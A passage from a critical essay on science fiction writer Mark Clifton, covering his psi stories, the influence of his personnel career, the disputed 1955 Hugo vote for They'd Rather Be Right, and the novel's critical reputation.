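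Kennedy insists that only people who refuse to think about the evidence for psi can dismiss it. He relies on J. B. Rhine, a Duke University researcher who tested whether people could guess cards and influence dice. Other laboratories had trouble repeating Rhine's results, and Kennedy answers with an analogy to an induction coil, which turns a low voltage into a high one. Anybody can "disprove" the coil by winding its core with nylon thread instead of wire, and he thinks a psychic surrounded by unbelievers fails for a similar reason.

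Campbell offered a related defence eleven months later, in an editorial in the same issue as "Clerical Error". He reported that a letter about radio waves and extrasensory perception had drawn more response than anything else in the magazine, and he offered to commission articles on "psionic machines", devices that supposedly amplified mental powers. One inventor had a US patent and claimed he could analyse a mineral from its photograph. Campbell admitted the devices were unreliable and often worked only for one person, and that their supposed results were nonsense by any known science. But he argued that a real discovery has to do something known methods can't, so the impossibility of the results was no reason to reject them. He expected a reproducible machine before 1975.

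No such machine appeared. Real and false discoveries can both look impossible at first, and only repeatable results can distinguish them. Both men argued in ways that excused the lack of those results. Clifton at least saw the difficulty. In the story, Kennedy tells the Swami that psi has always lacked permanent evidence, and Auerbach's cylinders provide it.

Clifton's and Campbell's views were so close that it is hard to tell who influenced whom. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds "inflamed Campbellian propaganda" for psi in the Bossy novel. But Clifton had already sold a psi story to Gold in 1952, so Campbell probably encouraged an existing interest.

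### How much does the job explain?

Personnel work gave Clifton material. At least five of his twenty-odd stories and one of his three novels have a hero who interviews or manages people for a living. "Sense from Thought Divide" is full of details that an outsider would be unlikely to invent, such as union leaders who stamp on their own coats, campaigners who want to ban cosmetics for women workers, and executives who wreck a project and then blame the department head. His co-authors can't account for this material, because "What Have I Done?" came out before his first collaboration and "Sense from Thought Divide" came out after his last.

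Other writers brought psychology into science fiction before Clifton. Isaac Asimov had introduced a robot psychologist in 1941, and Alfred Bester's *The Demolished Man*, about a murderer who hides his motive from himself, began in *Galaxy* four months before Clifton's first story appeared. The publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's is therefore wrong to credit Clifton with bringing "the full range of psychological insights" to the genre almost single-handedly.

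Clifton's characters are also mostly types. Kennedy decides within minutes that the lieutenant is one of those vain young men who choose jobs with a uniform. Kingston's secretary is ambitious, Moss is a pedant, and both do what Kingston expects. Science Fiction Ruminations complains of "a complete lack of character development" in *Eight Keys to Eden*. This reliance on types may be the clearest effect of personnel work on his fiction, since interviewers learn to recognise types from short meetings.

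Even so, other writers used quick judgements of strangers without having worked in personnel, and readers had enjoyed them since Sherlock Holmes. *Double Star*, by the former naval officer Robert Heinlein, began in the same issue as "Clerical Error". It opens with an out-of-work actor who recognises a stranger as a spaceman from his walk and the way he lifts his glass.

Clifton's career explains his use of psi powers least of all. Campbell was promoting them to all his readers, and Riley wrote about them without Clifton in *Project Hi-Psi* (Riley, 2019). The treatment Bossy gives also resembles dianetics, which was said to improve memory and health by clearing away old mental damage.

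Personnel work is a better explanation than Campbell's guidance for how Clifton's heroes solve problems. Kennedy and Kingston succeed by predicting what a general, a typist or a hospital guard will do next, not by inventing anything. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits Campbell's guidance for Clifton's habit of writing about psychology in the tone of engineering. Campbell did want that from his writers, but few of them could have drawn on twenty-odd years of watching how people behave in a large organisation.

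## How was his work received, in his lifetime and since?

Clifton won a Hugo for *They'd Rather Be Right* just over three years after his first story appeared. The award has probably done his reputation more harm than good, because fans who argue about the worst novel to win a Hugo usually pick this one. His admirers prefer the short stories, which fewer people have written about.

### The 1955 vote

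The 1955 World Science Fiction Convention met in Cleveland from 2 to 5 September, with about 380 people attending. Fans had given the first Hugos in 1953, but the 1954 convention declined to run them. The Cleveland convention revived them, as Fancyclopedia's *1955 Worldcon* records. No permanent rules existed, so the organisers wrote their own, according to *Available Documents*, a page kept by WSFS, the society behind the convention.

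Members voted before the convention on a single ballot, with no shortlist. DeVore and Franson (1969), in *A History of The Hugo, Nebula and International Fantasy Award*, explain that nominations began only in 1959, because until then the votes had scattered among so many titles. Howard DeVore counted the Cleveland ballots and later gave his records to another fan, Fred Patten. Fancyclopedia's *1955 Best Novel Hugo* reports the result from Patten, and the last row here is calculated by subtraction.

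| Novel | Votes |
|---|---|
| *They'd Rather Be Right* | 10 |
| *Hell's Pavement*, by Damon Knight | 7 |
| Two other novels | 4 each |
| *Gladiator-at-Law*, by Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth | 3 |
| Twenty other novels | 24 between them |
| Total | 52 |

If two of the ten had switched to Knight, he would have won. The figures are second-hand, and they are odd because Franson wrote in DeVore's own 1969 booklet that vote totals weren't available. Perhaps DeVore had mislaid his records and found them later. The wide scatter of votes does match Franson's description of the early ballots.

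Critics who think the voters chose badly usually list 1954 novels that have lasted. In *Hugo Nomination Recommendations, 1955*, Horton (2022) puts Tolkien's *The Fellowship of the Ring* first and Edgar Pangborn's *A Mirror for Observers* second, and adds Richard Matheson's *I Am Legend*. Pangborn's book won that year's International Fantasy Award. Others add Isaac Asimov's *The Caves of Steel* and Hal Clement's *Mission of Gravity*, though magazines had serialised both in 1953, which arguably made them too old to be eligible.

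Horton's list leaves out *Hell's Pavement*, the book that came closest to winning. It was a 1955 paperback, and the voters weren't confined to 1954, since they gave the short-fiction awards to stories from the January and May 1955 issues of *Astounding*. Tolkien probably had little chance, since his book was a fantasy and only the first part of a longer story. In *The Best Science Fiction of 1953* (2004), Horton had called 1954 a weak year for novels. The novelist Jo Walton, writing for Reactor, looked at much the same books and called it "a vintage year".

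### Why did it win?

The usual explanation for the Clifton result is that *Astounding* readers organised. At the 1953 awards *Galaxy* had tied with *Astounding* for best magazine, and a *Galaxy* serial, *The Demolished Man*, had won best novel. Fancyclopedia's *1955 Hugos* says the Clifton result was "apparently due to a bloc vote" by *Astounding* readers who resented this. Horton repeats the story as something he has heard. The 1955 results did favour *Astounding*, which won best magazine and had published all three fiction winners. One of its regular artists also won best artist.

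The vote counts don't suggest an organized bloc, though. Fancyclopedia's *1955 Best Professional Magazine Hugo* gives *Astounding* 27 of 62 votes. The serial got only ten, so at least seventeen people who voted for the magazine did not vote for its serial. The novelette award fits a bloc even less well. According to Fancyclopedia's *1955 Best Novelette Hugo*, Walter M. Miller's "The Darfsteller" won with three votes, against two each for seven other stories. Five people voting together would easily have beaten that. A simpler explanation is that many of the voters read *Astounding* every month, and a four-part serial there was one of the few new novels that a good number of them had read.

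Bloc voting would not have shocked anyone, because the organisers of the first Hugos had themselves invited fans to do it. File 770's *The First Ever Call For Hugo Bloc Voting* reproduces their invitation, from a progress report of August 1953. But Mike Glyer, who runs the site, adds that the 1955 convention's publications don't discuss how members should vote. People who repeat the bloc-vote story cite no letter, fanzine or voter from 1955.

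Another rumour blames Scientology, the movement that Hubbard built out of dianetics. The British critic David Langford mentions it in Ansible's *Rotten Apple*, a 2008 column, and attributes it to "paranoid fans". It presumably started because Bossy's treatment resembles dianetics. However, Campbell had left Hubbard's dianetics foundation in 1951, and nobody has named a Scientologist who voted. The rumour may have spread further because of later allegations, described by Kirkus Reviews, that Hubbard's followers voted together in 1987 to make his novel *Black Genesis* a Hugo finalist.

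Langford thinks it more likely that readers voted for Clifton because they loved his short stories. Horton calls him "very popular at the time" and expects that "What Thin Partitions" and "Crazy Joey" would have been contenders if the 1954 convention had given awards. The radio series *X Minus One* also dramatised "Star, Bright". Walton goes further and suggests that people voted on Clifton's past work without reading the novel. That is hard to believe of *Astounding* readers, since the magazine serialised the novel and published most of his stories. But the vote was so scattered that he needed only ten admirers, and a writer with four *Astounding* covers in nineteen issues surely had that many.

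### Which version did the critics read?

The 1955 voters read the novel as a serial, but most of its critics have read a later version. Gnome Press, a small publisher of science fiction hardbacks, brought it out as a book in October 1957. The page *67. They'd Rather Be Right*, on a site about the firm's books, describes the text as rewritten from the magazine version. Gnome printed 5,000 copies, priced at three dollars each, and remaindered 2,065 of them. In 1958 *Galaxy*'s publisher issued an abridged paperback as *The Forever Machine*.

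No new edition appeared until 1981, when the Donning Company published what *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* calls a "restored text" under the original title. The encyclopedia doesn't specify whether Donning went back to the serial or only restored what the paperback had cut. A 1992 Carroll & Graf edition, again called *The Forever Machine*, placed "Crazy Joey" and "Hide! Hide! Witch!" before the novel.

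The book got poor reviews even in 1958. Anthony Boucher, who had presented the awards in Cleveland as toastmaster, complained in *Fantasy and Science Fiction* of its authors' "credulous machinolatry" (worship of machines) and said they couldn't keep a story moving. Floyd Gale, reviewing it in *Galaxy* that summer, found it "passably workmanlike" but full of loose ends. Gale was Horace Gold's brother, and *Galaxy*'s own publisher was selling the paperback, so he had some reason to be kind.

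Rewriting might account for loose ends or a slow story, but it doesn't explain Langford's verdict, because he reviewed the 1981 edition. In *They'd Rather Be Right*, Ansible's 1982 review, he liked the central idea and the glimpses of a sinister, McCarthyist America. He objected that Clifton and Riley lecture instead of showing anything happen to anybody, and restoring cut passages was unlikely to fix that. For example, when Mabel gives up half of what she believes in exchange for youth, they tell the reader that she has suffered but never show what she felt.

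The edition matters more for *Regrets, I've Had A Few* (Nicoll, 2024), which found the book less awful than its reputation but a structural mess, like a string of short stories. Nicoll's synopsis starts with Joey as a troubled boy and then jumps thirteen years, so he had evidently read a version that included the two earlier stories. Part of what he read was therefore actually a string of short stories, which the Hugo voters weren't judging.

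How much the 1957 rewriting changed is still an open question. It would not be hard to answer by comparing the Gnome edition with the four original instalments, all of which are scanned at the Internet Archive.

### Is it really the worst winner?

Sam Jordison, who was reading through the Hugo winners for the *Guardian* in 2008, called the novel "appalling" and wondered whether a public vote was a good way to choose a prizewinner. Horton described it in 2004 as pretty much the consensus choice for worst Hugo winner. That consensus is partly self-reinforcing, however. Walton gives the book as the correct answer to a trivia question about the worst winner, but admits that she has never read it.

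Josh Wimmer, who reviewed the novel in io9's *What Do You Know?*, expected it to be terrible and was pleasantly surprised. He agreed with Langford that the authors lecture, but pointed out that Heinlein and Asimov do too. He thought the novel's repeated point, that people know very little and cling to what they think they know, was worth making. He also found it true to life that the treatment fails unless the patient wants to change. But he would have cut the last chapter, and he didn't go so far as to recommend seeking out a copy.

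Horton has softened as well. In *Which books/covers/authors intrigue you?* (2022), a discussion on the blog Science Fiction Ruminations, he called the novel truly ambitious, though he disliked its ideas and didn't think it worked. Another reader there suggested that without the Hugo, people might be recommending it as an overlooked book. That seems fair, since the early winners included *The Demolished Man* and *Double Star*, and a clumsy novel with one good idea looks much worse beside those than it would among forgotten paperbacks.

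Accounts of Clifton's career quote no reviews of *Eight Keys to Eden* or *When They Come from Space* from when they were published. Langford thought both "much better" than the prizewinner. The blogger who runs Science Fiction Ruminations calls *Eight Keys to Eden* average.

### Clifton's advocates

Clifton's fame faded quickly after he died in 1963. The first serious attempt to revive it was *The Science Fiction of Mark Clifton*, which Southern Illinois University Press published in 1980. Barry Malzberg and the anthologist Martin H. Greenberg (not the Martin Greenberg who ran Gnome Press) edited the book. They chose eleven stories, about half of Clifton's short fiction, including the two Bossy stories but not the novel. Judith Merril, the friend he had written to about his personnel work, contributed a memoir and appreciation. Malzberg also included an essay on Clifton in *The Engines of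 the Night*, his 1982 book about science fiction.

In 2010 Clifton received the Cordwainer Smith Rediscovery Award, which the Cordwainer Smith Foundation gives to draw readers back to neglected authors. Project Gutenberg began putting his stories online for free in 2007, and Dover published a second collection, *What Have I Done?*, in 2020, so his work is far easier to find now than it was in the 1970s.

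In the 1980 collection, Malzberg argued that Clifton, "unlike any writer before him", applied "the full range of sophisticated psychological insight" to standard science fiction themes such as alien invasion and space colonisation. He added that this approach had since become standard among science fiction writers. The publisher's synopsis of the Dover collection repeats the phrase almost word for word forty years later, so it isn't an independent opinion. Merril wrote as a friend, and one contributor to the 2022 discussion discounts Malzberg's enthusiasm a little because Malzberg is just as passionate about Rick Raphael, a much less admired *Astounding* writer.

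The first part of the claim is too strong, as Asimov's and Bester's earlier work shows. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is generally less enthusiastic about Clifton, finding his prose "slightly awkward" and his wit occasionally heavy, though it grants him "a comfortable lucidity and optimism" about technology. This doesn't refute Malzberg, since a clumsy stylist can still be an innovator. The Encyclopedia also holds that Clifton owed his approach to Campbell, which is more damaging to Malzberg's case. If that is right, later writers could have picked up the approach from the magazine without reading Clifton.

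A claim that Clifton influenced other writers needs named examples, and Frank Herbert is a plausible one. His first novel, *Under Pressure*, began in *Astounding* in late 1955, and its hero is a military psychologist working undercover on a submarine. Herbert was writing for the same editor three years after Clifton's story about a psychologist in an employment office. But a reader who praises the novel in the 2022 discussion compares its psychology to Bester and Theodore Sturgeon, not Clifton. Philip K. Dick's brother-in-law, Apostolides, connected him to Clifton, but that doesn't show that Dick learned anything from Clifton's stories. A letter or interview in which either man credited Clifton would be real evidence, but Clifton's advocates haven't produced one.
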